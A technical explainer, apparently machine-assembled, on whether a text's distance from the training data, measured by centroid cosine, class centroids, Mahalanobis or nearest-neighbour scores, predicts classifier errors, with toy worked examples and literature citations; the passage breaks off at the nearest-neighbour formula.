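# Distance from the training data as a predictor of errors in text classifiers

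## Text classifiers, representations and distribution shift

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or spam or not spam for emails. To train a supervised classifier, people label thousands of texts by hand, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs mostly match those labels. The classifier then labels texts that nobody has labeled by hand. Some of its labels are wrong, and a label alone doesn't show whether it is correct.

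A text classifier's parameters are fitted to its training data, so it should be more likely to misclassify a text that is unlike any in that data. Classifiers already represent each text as a list of numbers, so we can measure how unusual a new text is by the distance between its numbers and the average over all training texts, called the training centroid. Experiments are needed to show whether this distance predicts errors.

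### From a text to a label

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative first turns a review, such as "dull plot, superb acting", into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the review's representation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses one of the simplest designs for film reviews. Each word has its own vector of 50 numbers, which training adjusts, and a review's representation is the average of its word vectors.

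Two invented numbers per word are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that after training "dull" stands at (−2, 1), "plot" at (0, 2), "superb" at (3, 1) and "acting" at (1, 2). The average is (0.5, 1.5). The classifier then computes a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up. With weights (1.2, 0.4) for positive and (−1.2, 0.4) for negative, the review scores 1.2 for positive and 0 for negative. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities that sum to one. For class k with score z_k,

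p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Here exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0) is 1, so the positive class gets a probability of 3.32 / 4.32, or about 0.77, and the negative class gets about 0.23. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, positive, and the confidence is that probability, 0.77.

The second number in the toy representation adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the label. If it were 150 instead of 1.5, the text would lie very far from the training centroid, but the classifier would still predict "positive" with confidence 0.77.

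Other designs produce the representation differently. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, put a single classification layer on top of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of English text. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, used word counts that give more weight to words found in few documents. Two texts can be close together in one representation and far apart in another, so a distance means little unless the reader knows which representation it comes from.

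Confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. The classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on IMDB film reviews mislabelled 11.9% of its test reviews, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 74%. This is partly because the softmax uses an exponential, so small additions to a score can change the probabilities a great deal. Confidence is still useful for ranking predictions, since a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. Every softmax classifier produces a confidence value without extra computation, which makes confidence the natural baseline for any distance measure.

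### Kinds of shift

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when the joint probability P(X, Y) of a text X and its correct label Y is the same as in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs. This distinction is clear enough for two sources of data but much less clear for a single text. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test pictures step by step. Accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious step at which the pictures became OOD. By convention, researchers treat the held-out part of the training data set as in-distribution and take OOD items from another data set.

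The joint probability can change in several ways, and González and colleagues built three of them from one collection of Amazon reviews.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the probability of a label given the text, P(Y | X), does not. González and colleagues produced this shift by varying the mix of book reviews and electronics reviews. In "these headphones are superb", the noun is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on book reviews, but "superb" is still praise.

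Class proportions can also change while the texts within each class stay the same. For example, the review "it arrived on Tuesday and I have used it twice" is about equally likely to be positive or negative if half of all reviews are negative, but it is probably negative if nine in ten are. No individual text becomes unusual. González and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and trained models on samples whose share of positive reviews ranged from 2% to 98%.

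In practice, class proportions can differ enormously between the training data and the data a classifier is used on. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected Nigerian tweets for a hate-speech classifier. Because hateful tweets are so rare, they used keywords to help choose one training sample, and 33% of it was hateful, compared with roughly 0.16% of a random sample of about 30,000 tweets. Average precision, a score for how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest, was 83–90% on the usual kind of curated test data and 34% on the random sample. Part of that fall is due to the change in proportions, since average precision drops when the class it measures gets rarer. The hateful tweets themselves also differed, as only 7.5% of those in the keyword sample contained none of the keywords, compared with 93.8% in the random sample.

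In concept shift the labelling rule changes. González and colleagues moved the number of stars at which a review counts as positive. A three-star review that says "does the job, nothing more" is positive if the cut is between two and three stars and negative if it is between three and four. Hupkes and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but a compliment about mascara. If only the rule changes, a distance computed from the text alone cannot detect it, because the three-star review has the same representation before and after. When the texts change as well, the usual definition of concept shift fails wherever the two sources have no inputs in common, because the training source gives no label there to compare with, as Chen and Xia (2025) point out in *General and Estimable Learning Bound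 Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*.

Researchers use the names for types of distribution shift inconsistently. "Label shift" means changed class proportions in Michel (2021), *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, but a changed labelling rule in Hupkes and colleagues. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes.

Much of the literature on OOD inputs is about new classes. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its labels. They call this semantic shift, and contrast it with background shift, a change in genre, topic or style that doesn't affect the words that determine the label, as when "movie" becomes "book" but "beautifully" stays. In the toy classifier, background shift changes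 the second number but not the first. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting OOD inputs targets only semantic shift. For studying errors, it is more useful to count any source that differs from the training source as OOD, because background shift can also cause errors.

### Near and far

Researchers grade out-of-distribution (OOD) data by how much it resembles the training data. Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on the seven most common topics in a set of news headlines. Their near-OOD data were headlines on ten other topics, plus tweets on similar subjects. Their far-OOD data were reviews of films, hotels and restaurants, and they classed texts in other languages as more distant still. A score based on the distance to the closest training headlines rated a headline on an unseen topic as farther away than one on a training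 topic about 80% of the time. It rated IMDB film reviews as farther away 99.8% of the time.

Researchers grade data as near or far by their own judgement of theme, task and style, and the grading varies between papers. *COOkeD* (2025), which deals with images, uses "near" only for new classes in an otherwise similar data set and "far" for data that also look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) also counts background shift as near, so restaurant and business reviews from Yelp are near-OOD for a classifier of film-review sentences. Baran and colleagues count the same Yelp reviews as far-OOD for their headline classifier.

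### Foreign and wrong

A classifier can correctly label an item that is foreign, meaning that it comes from outside the training source, and can mislabel one that is not. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed two detection problems side by side, error detection (deciding whether the classifier's label for an item is wrong) and OOD detection (deciding whether the item comes from a different source). The invented texts below show the four combinations for a classifier trained on film reviews.

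| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| **From the training source** | "A superb film, beautifully acted." Predicted positive. | "Superb cast, gorgeous sets, and I still want my money back." Predicted positive, correct label negative. |
| **From another source** | "The soup was superb and the waiter was lovely." Predicted positive. | "This mascara doesn't run, even in the rain." Predicted negative, correct label positive. |

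OOD detection separates the rows and error detection separates the columns. The rows depend only on where the texts came from, but the columns depend on the classifier, so retraining it would move some texts from one column to the other.

Texts can be easy to distinguish from the training data without being more likely to be misclassified. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge sentiment on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and then ran it on Yelp reviews. Accuracy was 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp, although a language model trained on SST-2 assigned a lower likelihood to the Yelp review than to the SST-2 sentence in about 99% of random pairs. Given 1,000 texts from each source, a perfect OOD detector would flag all the Yelp reviews, about 56 of them misclassified, and pass all the SST-2 sentences, about 62 of them misclassified. Discarding the flagged half would therefore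 remove 56 of the 118 errors, slightly fewer than the 59 expected from discarding half the texts at random.

This is one favourable pair, and shift often does hurt performance. The same authors' Yelp-trained classifier scored 98.2% on Yelp but 88.9% on SST-2. Still, Guérin and colleagues' objection holds in general. Even a perfect OOD detector rejects correct predictions on out-of-distribution items, which makes the system less useful, and accepts errors on in-distribution items, which makes it less safe. The first problem disappears only when the out-of-distribution items belong to new classes, since no prediction on these items can be correct.

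The more recent *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separately scores how well an input matches the training distribution and how trustworthy its predicted label is, and accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. In one of its image experiments, a training method called CutMix made a classifier better at detecting images from outside the training distribution but worse at ranking its own mistakes on images from within it.

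### Two forms of the hypothesis

Distance from the training data is most directly a measure of how far out-of-distribution (OOD) a text is. The hypothesis tested here is that it also predicts errors, even among in-distribution texts. Results on images give some reason to expect this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every OOD detector it tested had more trouble telling OOD images from misclassified in-distribution images than from correctly classified ones, so misclassified images look somewhat OOD to these detectors.

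In an example from *Azimuth* (2022), a tool for analysing classifier errors, a query that mentioned "travel time" belonged to the class "distance", but the classifier's top choice was "travel alert", at 41% confidence. The most similar training queries had the right label but did not contain the word "travel". Most of the training queries that did contain it were labelled "travel alert".

The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker, group form, misclassified items are farther from the training centroid on average than correctly classified ones. In the stronger, item form, distance can be used to identify which individual predictions are wrong. The item form implies the group form, but a difference in averages is not enough to identify individual errors.

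A made-up example shows how errors can be farther from the training data on average while distance still predicts individual errors poorly. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 texts and gets 1,000 wrong. The distances of the correctly labeled texts follow a bell curve with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, and those of the errors follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.33. With samples this large, the difference in means is about nine standard errors, so any significance test would detect it. Yet a randomly chosen error is farther out than a randomly chosen correct text only about 58% of the time (this probability is the AUROC), where guessing would give 50%. A human who reviewed the 1,000 farthest texts would find about 155 errors, compared with 100 in a random batch, and would miss the other 845.

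Distance may have no practical use even if there is strong evidence for the group form. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a centroid distance on an image classifier with 92.9% accuracy. Distance ranked an error above a correct prediction 82% of the time, far better than in the made-up case. Confidence did so 92% of the time, and a score that combined distance with the confidence-type signals did so 88% of the time. These results come from one training run of one network on images, and the paper claims no more for them. They still show that, for the item form to be worth acting on, distance has to rank errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, or at least improve the ranking when the two are combined.

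## Computing an item's distance from the training data

To measure a text's distance from the training data, a researcher has to choose a representation, a reference point such as the training centroid, and a distance formula. Each choice can change which texts rank as farthest.

### Choosing the representation

The oldest kind of representation counts words. González and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. In an invented set of 1,000 film reviews, log(N/n) is 0 for "the", which occurs in every review, 0.69 for "film", which occurs in 500, and 6.2 for "turgid", which occurs in two.

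Under TF-IDF, a text is far from the training centroid when it uses words that few training texts use. "Superb film" and "excellent movie" have no word in common, so the cosine distance between them is 1, the same as between two texts on unrelated subjects. A single rare word can also put a short text far from the centroid. In "a turgid film", "turgid" has nine times the weight of "film", whether or not it helps to predict the label.

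The vocabulary comes from the training data, and the vector leaves out any word that isn't in it. A text written entirely in another language can get a vector of zeros, which has no direction and so no cosine distance. The texts least like the training data may then drop out of the analysis unless somebody looks for them. Katritsis, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *dialogi*, had a similar problem with missing vectors when they classified papers on drug-induced liver injury. They represented each paper partly by averaging the vectors of the chemicals it mentions. Their software found a chemical in 86% of the relevant papers but only 56% of the irrelevant ones, so a missing vector was itself a clue to the label. In a different setting, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, added 0.000001 to their representations to avoid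 dividing by zero, which gives a zero vector an arbitrary direction.

A frozen sentence encoder is a pretrained neural network that turns a text into a vector and isn't trained further for the task. Developers usually train these encoders to give texts with similar meanings vectors at a small angle to each other, so an item far from the training texts is unlike them in content or style. "Superb film" and "excellent movie" should be close together, but "superb film" and "dreadful film" may be close too, because they share a subject. The encoder's distances are an independent check because they don't depend on the classifier under study, but they give differences that are irrelevant to the label as much weight as relevant ones.

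The third common choice is the output of the classifier's own last hidden layer, the vector that the final layer multiplies by the class weights. Many text classifiers are pretrained models that developers fine-tune, which means they continue the training on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning tends to move texts of one class together and texts of different classes apart. Distance then measures how much a text differs from the training texts in the features that the classifier uses, and two texts that look very different to a reader can have almost the same vector.

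Fine-tuning can have a large effect. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the same distance formula to the language model BERT before and after fine-tuning, and its AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests to a virtual assistant rose from 75% to 98%. The length of training also matters. In their experiment on DNA sequences, the formula's AUROC fell from 66% after 50,000 training steps to 53% after 500,000, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. A distance taken from a classifier's hidden layer therefore depends on the classifier's current state and needs to be recomputed after retraining.

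### Pooling token vectors

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one vector per token. Pooling turns these into a single vector for the text. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, as the film-review classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel does with its word vectors. Other models use the vector of a special token placed at the start of every text. Models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2, build each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole text.

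Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen encoders, including all three kinds, in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. Other similarity measures matched human judgements of sentence pairs better than cosine did on some encoders but had no advantage on others. Pooling did not explain the difference, since the gain in rank correlation from the best alternative measure ranged from about zero to 0.148 (for GPT-2) among the mean-pooled encoders alone.

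Pooling affects which texts count as unusual. If ten tokens of a 200-token review concern an unfamiliar subject, they make up 5% of the average under mean pooling and move the review's vector only slightly. In a two-word review, one odd word accounts for half of the vector. Short texts therefore tend to scatter more widely around the centroid, so text length is worth recording beside the distance. Software that processes texts in batches fills up the shorter ones with empty tokens, and a common programming error is to include these in the average, which artificially pulls short texts toward one another.

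### The centroid and the cosine distance

Let v_1, ..., v_N be the representations of the N training texts. The training centroid c is their average:

c = (1/N) Σ_i v_i.

The cosine distance of a new text with representation v is

d(v) = 1 − (v · c) / (|v| |c|),

where v · c is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 if v points the same way as the centroid, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. TF-IDF vectors contain no negative numbers, so their distances never exceed 1. Some papers put an extra factor of one half in front. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, do this, so their distances are half as large but rank texts in the same order.

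If the training vectors differ in length, normalising them before averaging can change the direction of the average. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost along the first axis because the first vector is much longer. Dividing each vector by its own length first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average, (0.5, 0.5), points halfway between them. Cosine distance ignores the length of the new text's vector, so it is more consistent to ignore the lengths of the training vectors too, by normalising them before averaging.

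When all the training vectors have length 1, there is a simple expression for the average distance of the training texts from their own centroid. The cosine between v_i and c is then v_i · c / |c|. The average of v_i · c over all training texts is c · c, or |c|², so the average cosine is |c|² / |c| = |c|. Therefore

average training distance = 1 − |c|.

The length of a centroid, |c|, is close to 1 if the vectors all point roughly the same way, and close to 0 if they cancel out. The squared length is the average cosine over all pairs of training texts. If a typical pair has cosine m and the training set is large, |c| is about √m, and the average training distance is about 1 − √m.

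Parupudi measured the average cosine between random pairs of sentences pooled from seven data sets. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to these averages.

| Encoder | Average cosine between random pairs | Average distance from the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.023 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.166 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.259 |
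| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.438 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.866 |

A raw distance means little without the average for the same representation and training set. A distance of 0.30 would be about thirteen times the average for RoBERTa, slightly above average for BERT, and far below average for MiniLM. For MiniLM, a text at right angles to the centroid has a distance of 1, which is only 0.134 above the average.

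*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) handles a similar problem by subtracting a baseline. The paper measures how similar a word's vectors are across different sentences. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between one word's vectors in two sentences means they are less alike than the vectors of two unrelated words typically are. The baseline is the average cosine among 1,000 randomly sampled word representations. For distance from a centroid, the corresponding step is to subtract the average distance of ordinary texts, or to report the share of them that lie closer to the centroid. Neither step changes the ranking of texts within one representation, but both make the numbers easier to interpret.

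### What cosine leaves out: vector length

Cosine distance ignores the length of a representation, but the length can affect the classifier's output. The toy review from the previous section had the representation (0.5, 1.5), and the classifier labeled it positive with confidence 0.77. Doubling the representation to (1, 3) leaves its cosine distances unchanged, but changes the scores from 1.2 and 0 to 2.4 and 0 and raises the confidence to 0.92.

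Evidence from images and speech suggests that the length of a vector, which a measure based only on angle ignores, is related to errors. Shalev and colleagues trained networks to output vectors close in angle to the word vectors of the correct label's name, using several sets of word vectors at once. Their training objective, a sum of cosine distances, did not directly reward any particular length. Yet they flagged an input as out-of-distribution when the squared lengths of its output vectors added up to less than a threshold, and they reported that their approach also helps to detect misclassified inputs.

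Length can also obscure a signal. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues ran each input through a network many times while switching off random units, and measured how widely the resulting vectors scattered. They expected OOD inputs to scatter more. With Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, a network trained on handwritten digits showed the opposite. The reason lies in how the squared Euclidean distance between vectors u and v breaks down:

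|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 |u| |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. Shorter vectors are closer together even at the same angle, and the OOD inputs tended to have shorter vectors. With cosine distance, the OOD images scattered more than the digits, as expected.

However, OOD vectors are not shorter in every network. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OOD images can have long vectors, and Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern does not hold in general. It is therefore risky to use a distance that assumes OOD vectors are shorter or longer. A researcher can use cosine distance for the angle, record the vector's length |v| in a separate column, and test whether either differs between errors and correct predictions.

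### What centring does to cosine

Centring subtracts the average training vector from every vector. Many standard procedures do this, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Katritsis and colleagues point out that centring changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 and a cosine distance of 0.2. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine distance of 2. The Euclidean distance is 2 both before and after.

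Centring the data on the training mean makes cosine distance to the training centroid undefined, because the centroid becomes the origin, a vector of length 0 with no direction. Software may not report an error, because rounding usually leaves tiny non-zero numbers in the computed centroid. The program then returns distances that look ordinary but are measured from a direction that is pure rounding error. Printing the centroid's length is a quick check, since it should not be close to zero (e.g. 0.0000000001).

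Researchers who need to centre the data can use Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. Katritsis and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, then applied PCA and used Euclidean distance. Euclidean and cosine distance rank pairs of length-1 vectors in the same order, and centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, so they still give that order afterwards. The centroids of individual classes also remain usable after centring, because they generally differ from the overall average.

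### Crowded directions

GPT-2 and RoBERTa have high pairwise cosines because their vectors are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into some directions instead of spreading evenly. Ethayarajh found that word representations from BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier language model, occupied a narrow cone in nearly every layer. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, so what counts as a large distance differs between layers of the same model.

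When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the distances between them are small, but that alone does not make the ranking by distance unreliable. A larger problem arises when a few dimensions carry most of the variation. Parupudi found that one of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 41% of the variance, so cosine comparisons depend heavily on that dimension. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if its most variable dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine of the nineteen encoders were crowded, including plain BERT and RoBERTa. E5-large was not, although its embeddings lie in a narrow cone, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.696.

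On the crowded encoders, cosine similarity agreed poorly with human judgements of sentence similarity, with an average rank correlation of 0.324. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the correlation to 0.417. On the well-spread encoders, the same step lowered it by 0.014 because the leading directions carried useful information. As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions from the crowded encoders. This reduced the advantage of other similarity measures over cosine by 10%, compared with 87% for the leading ten. The experiments tested sentence similarity, not classifier errors, so they don't show that removing directions improves error detection, but they do give a reason to check the variance of each dimension before trusting cosine distances from a plain language model.

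### Arbitrary scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection to cosine similarity. They studied matrix factorisation, a technique used in recommender systems, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying a dimension of the user vectors by any positive number and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it changes the cosines but leaves every prediction the same, so training does not determine the cosines. In one case they worked out, the cosine similarity between any two different items was exactly zero.

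The final layer of a text classifier also computes dot products, so the toy classifier can show the effect. If the training centroid is (1, 1), the review at (0.5, 1.5) has a distance of 0.106 from it, and another review at (2, 0.5) has a distance of 0.143. If we divide the second number of every vector by ten and multiply the matching weights by ten, from 0.4 to 4, every text keeps its scores, label and confidence. But the distances become 0.018 and 0.003, so the review that was nearer to the centroid is now farther from it.

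In practice, training settles on a scale. Steck and colleagues showed that the solution is unique when training penalizes the size of each set of vectors separately, with a penalty similar to one developers often use for neural networks. They left open whether the resulting cosines are the most meaningful. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems because developers apply different penalties to different layers.

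Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics behind the warning about cosine similarity but disputes that the warning applies generally. If training itself forces every vector to have length 1, rescaling a solution generally breaks that constraint, so the scales are no longer arbitrary. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. By this argument, cosine distance suits sentence encoders trained with cosine similarity, but is less well justified in the last hidden layer of an ordinary softmax classifier. The argument is about geometry, so finding out how much it matters for a given classifier takes an experiment.

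### When the centroid sits between the classes

Distance from the training centroid has a more serious problem, even in a well-behaved representation. The centroid averages over all classes, so it may lie where there are no training texts.

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, with class A texts represented as (1, 0, 0) and class B texts as (0, 1, 0). The training centroid is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A typical text of either class has a cosine of 0.707 with the centroid, so its distance is 0.293. An ambiguous text, midway between the classes at (0.707, 0.707, 0), points in the same direction as the centroid and has a distance of 0. A text on a new subject, at (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to the centroid and has a distance of 1.

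Among texts that belong to A or B, the classifier is most likely to misclassify the ambiguous text, which lies nearest to the centroid. In this representation, the hypothesis that errors lie farther out holds for unfamiliar texts but not for ambiguous ones. In a test set with many ambiguous texts and few unfamiliar ones, errors would lie closer to the centroid than correct predictions do.

A text midway between two classes can still be closer to the training data than a typical text when there are more classes. With ten equally common classes, each on its own axis, the midway text has a distance of 0.553 and a typical text has 0.684.

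Unequal class sizes also distort the distance. If 90% of the training texts belong to class A, the centroid is (0.9, 0.1, 0). A typical text of class A then has a distance of 0.006, an ambiguous text 0.219 and a typical text of class B 0.890. The distance mostly reflects whether a text belongs to the rare class. Classifiers often make more mistakes on rare classes, so distance could predict errors quite well here just by identifying texts of class B, but the predicted label would identify them almost as well. Giving every class equal weight in the average puts the centroid back at 45 degrees, but then the ambiguous text is again the nearest to it.

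### Distance to the nearest class centroid

The usual remedy is to compute a centroid for each class and take the smallest distance. If class k has N_k training texts, its class centroid is

c_k = (1/N_k) Σ v_i, summed over the training texts of class k,

and the distance is

d_class(v) = min_k [1 − cos(v, c_k)].

In the example with two classes this puts the three texts in a more sensible order.

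| Text | Representation | Distance to training centroid | Distance to nearest class centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.293 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0 | 0.293 |
| New subject | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues proposed this score for detecting OOD images. They began with the score that a classifier's last layer computes for class k, w_k · v + b_k, where w_k holds the class weights and b_k is a constant. The dot product equals |w_k| |v| cos(w_k, v). They kept only the cosine and replaced w_k with the class centroid. As a check, they labelled each image with the class whose centroid had the highest cosine. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this gave 95.0% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the original classifier, so the two sets of labels must agree on at least about 90% of the images.

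This close agreement helps to explain why the distance may add little to the classifier's own confidence, since both depend on where a text lies relative to the same class regions. But confidence depends on how much better one class fits than the others. The ambiguous text and the text on a new subject are each as close to A as to B, so both would get a confidence of about one half, even though their distances from the training data differ.

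A researcher can instead measure the distance to the centroid of the predicted class rather than to the nearest centroid. The two distances are equal unless the classifier chooses a class other than the nearest one. In that case the distance to the predicted class is larger, and the mismatch is a reason to doubt the prediction.

The method requires training labels and assumes that each class forms one cluster, which is often false. Negative product reviews, for example, may include one group about broken goods and another about late deliveries. If these groups lie on different axes, the centroid of the negative class falls between them, so it has the same problem as the training centroid. Cosine distance also treats every direction away from the class centroid alike, even if the texts of a class vary much more in some directions than in others.

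### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance accounts for these differences in spread. Suppose the texts of a class have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A text one unit from the centre along the first axis is half a standard deviation out, which is ordinary, while a text one unit from the centre along the second is two standard deviations out. Their Euclidean distances are equal, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.25 and 4.

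With many dimensions that may vary together, the spread takes the form of a covariance matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of dimensions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute one matrix S for all classes together. They subtract from each training vector the centroid of its own class and average the products of the differences:

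S = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i in class k} (v_i − c_k)(v_i − c_k)ᵀ.

The distance to class k, and the final score, are

M_k(v) = (v − c_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − c_k), and M(v) = min_k M_k(v).

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, divides out the spread. M_k is the squared distance, but leaving out the square root doesn't affect the ranking.

The formula assumes that the vectors of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve and that these curves all have the same shape. Under that assumption, M_k measures how improbable a vector is for class k. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that if the classes follow such curves, the probability of each class given the vector has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, and they say only that a trained softmax classifier's vectors might be distributed this way. They then showed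 that assigning images to the class with the smallest M_k was about as accurate as the softmax layer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes that result as support for the assumption.

Accuracy is a weak test of the assumed bell-curve shape, however, because the nearest class can be right even if the shape is wrong. Müller and Hein tested the shape directly on image classifiers. In one network, SwinV2, vector lengths varied far more than the bell-curve model predicts, both within and between classes. Images with long vectors received large Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were OOD, and OOD images with short vectors, such as plain black ones, tended to be classified as familiar. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 58.2% of the OOD ones. The figure was 31.3% for a slightly less accurate network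 whose vector lengths roughly matched the bell-curve model. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before computing the centroids and S consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by the arbitrary scales of the dimensions. Multiplying one dimension by ten makes both the differences and the standard deviation along it ten times as large, so the two factors cancel. More generally, any invertible linear change of the representation leaves M_k unchanged. This no longer holds if the vectors are first scaled to length 1, because their original lengths depend on the scales of the dimensions.

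Estimating S takes a lot of data, because with 768 dimensions it has 589,824 entries, about half of them distinct. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions, S has no inverse. Even with enough texts, some directions may have almost no variation, and dividing by a spread close to zero magnifies noise. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) describes how this happens when a frozen encoder is applied to a narrow new task that uses only some of its features. The paper's remedy is to keep only the highest-variance directions that together account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. Another option, which needs less computation, is to ignore relations between dimensions and keep only the variance of each one.

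Results published as "Mahalanobis" may also include more than this formula. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation data, and slightly altered each input image to bring it closer to its nearest class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of house numbers, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, and both additions together raised it to 99.1%. A text classifier can't copy the alteration step directly, because pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts and words can't.

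### Relative Mahalanobis distance

To find out why Mahalanobis distance often fails on OOD inputs that resemble the training data, Ren and colleagues split the distance into contributions from separate directions. They used a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The OOD images lay clearly farther out than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the two sets had similar distances in all the remaining directions. The score adds up the contributions from every direction, so the many uninformative ones obscured the useful ones.

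Their remedy subtracts a background distance. They fit one more bell curve to all the training data regardless of class, with the training centroid c and an overall covariance matrix S_0, and define

R_k(v) = M_k(v) − M_0(v), where M_0(v) = (v − c)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (v − c).

The score is again the smallest value over all classes. In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the class curves and the overall curve are nearly identical, so their contributions to the score cancel. The AUROC in the CIFAR experiment rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

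In the example with two classes, if every class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the three directions, the ambiguous text has a distance of 58.6 to the nearest class and a background distance of 8.6. For the text on a new subject, these distances are 200 and 150. The relative distance is 50 for both. Only the direction that separates A from B affects it, and both texts lie halfway between the classes in that direction. Subtracting the background distance also cancels the new subject's displacement along the third axis, where the classes don't differ.

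The relative distance behaves more like a measure of how poorly a text fits any one class, compared with the training data as a whole, than a measure of unfamiliarity. This could suit error detection, where ambiguous texts matter, but it is a drawback if the aim is to notice texts that are unusual in ways the labels don't depend on. In Ren and colleagues' text experiment, subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole helped greatly with the pretrained BERT but made almost no difference after fine-tuning. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

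### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods compare a text with individual training texts instead of with centroids. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the standard version for images. The method scales all representations to length 1 and uses the Euclidean distance from the new item to its k-th nearest training item. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so ranking the training items by cosine gives the same neighbours.

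A variant averages over the k neighbours instead:

d_k(v) = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos(v, v_i), summed over the k nearest training items.

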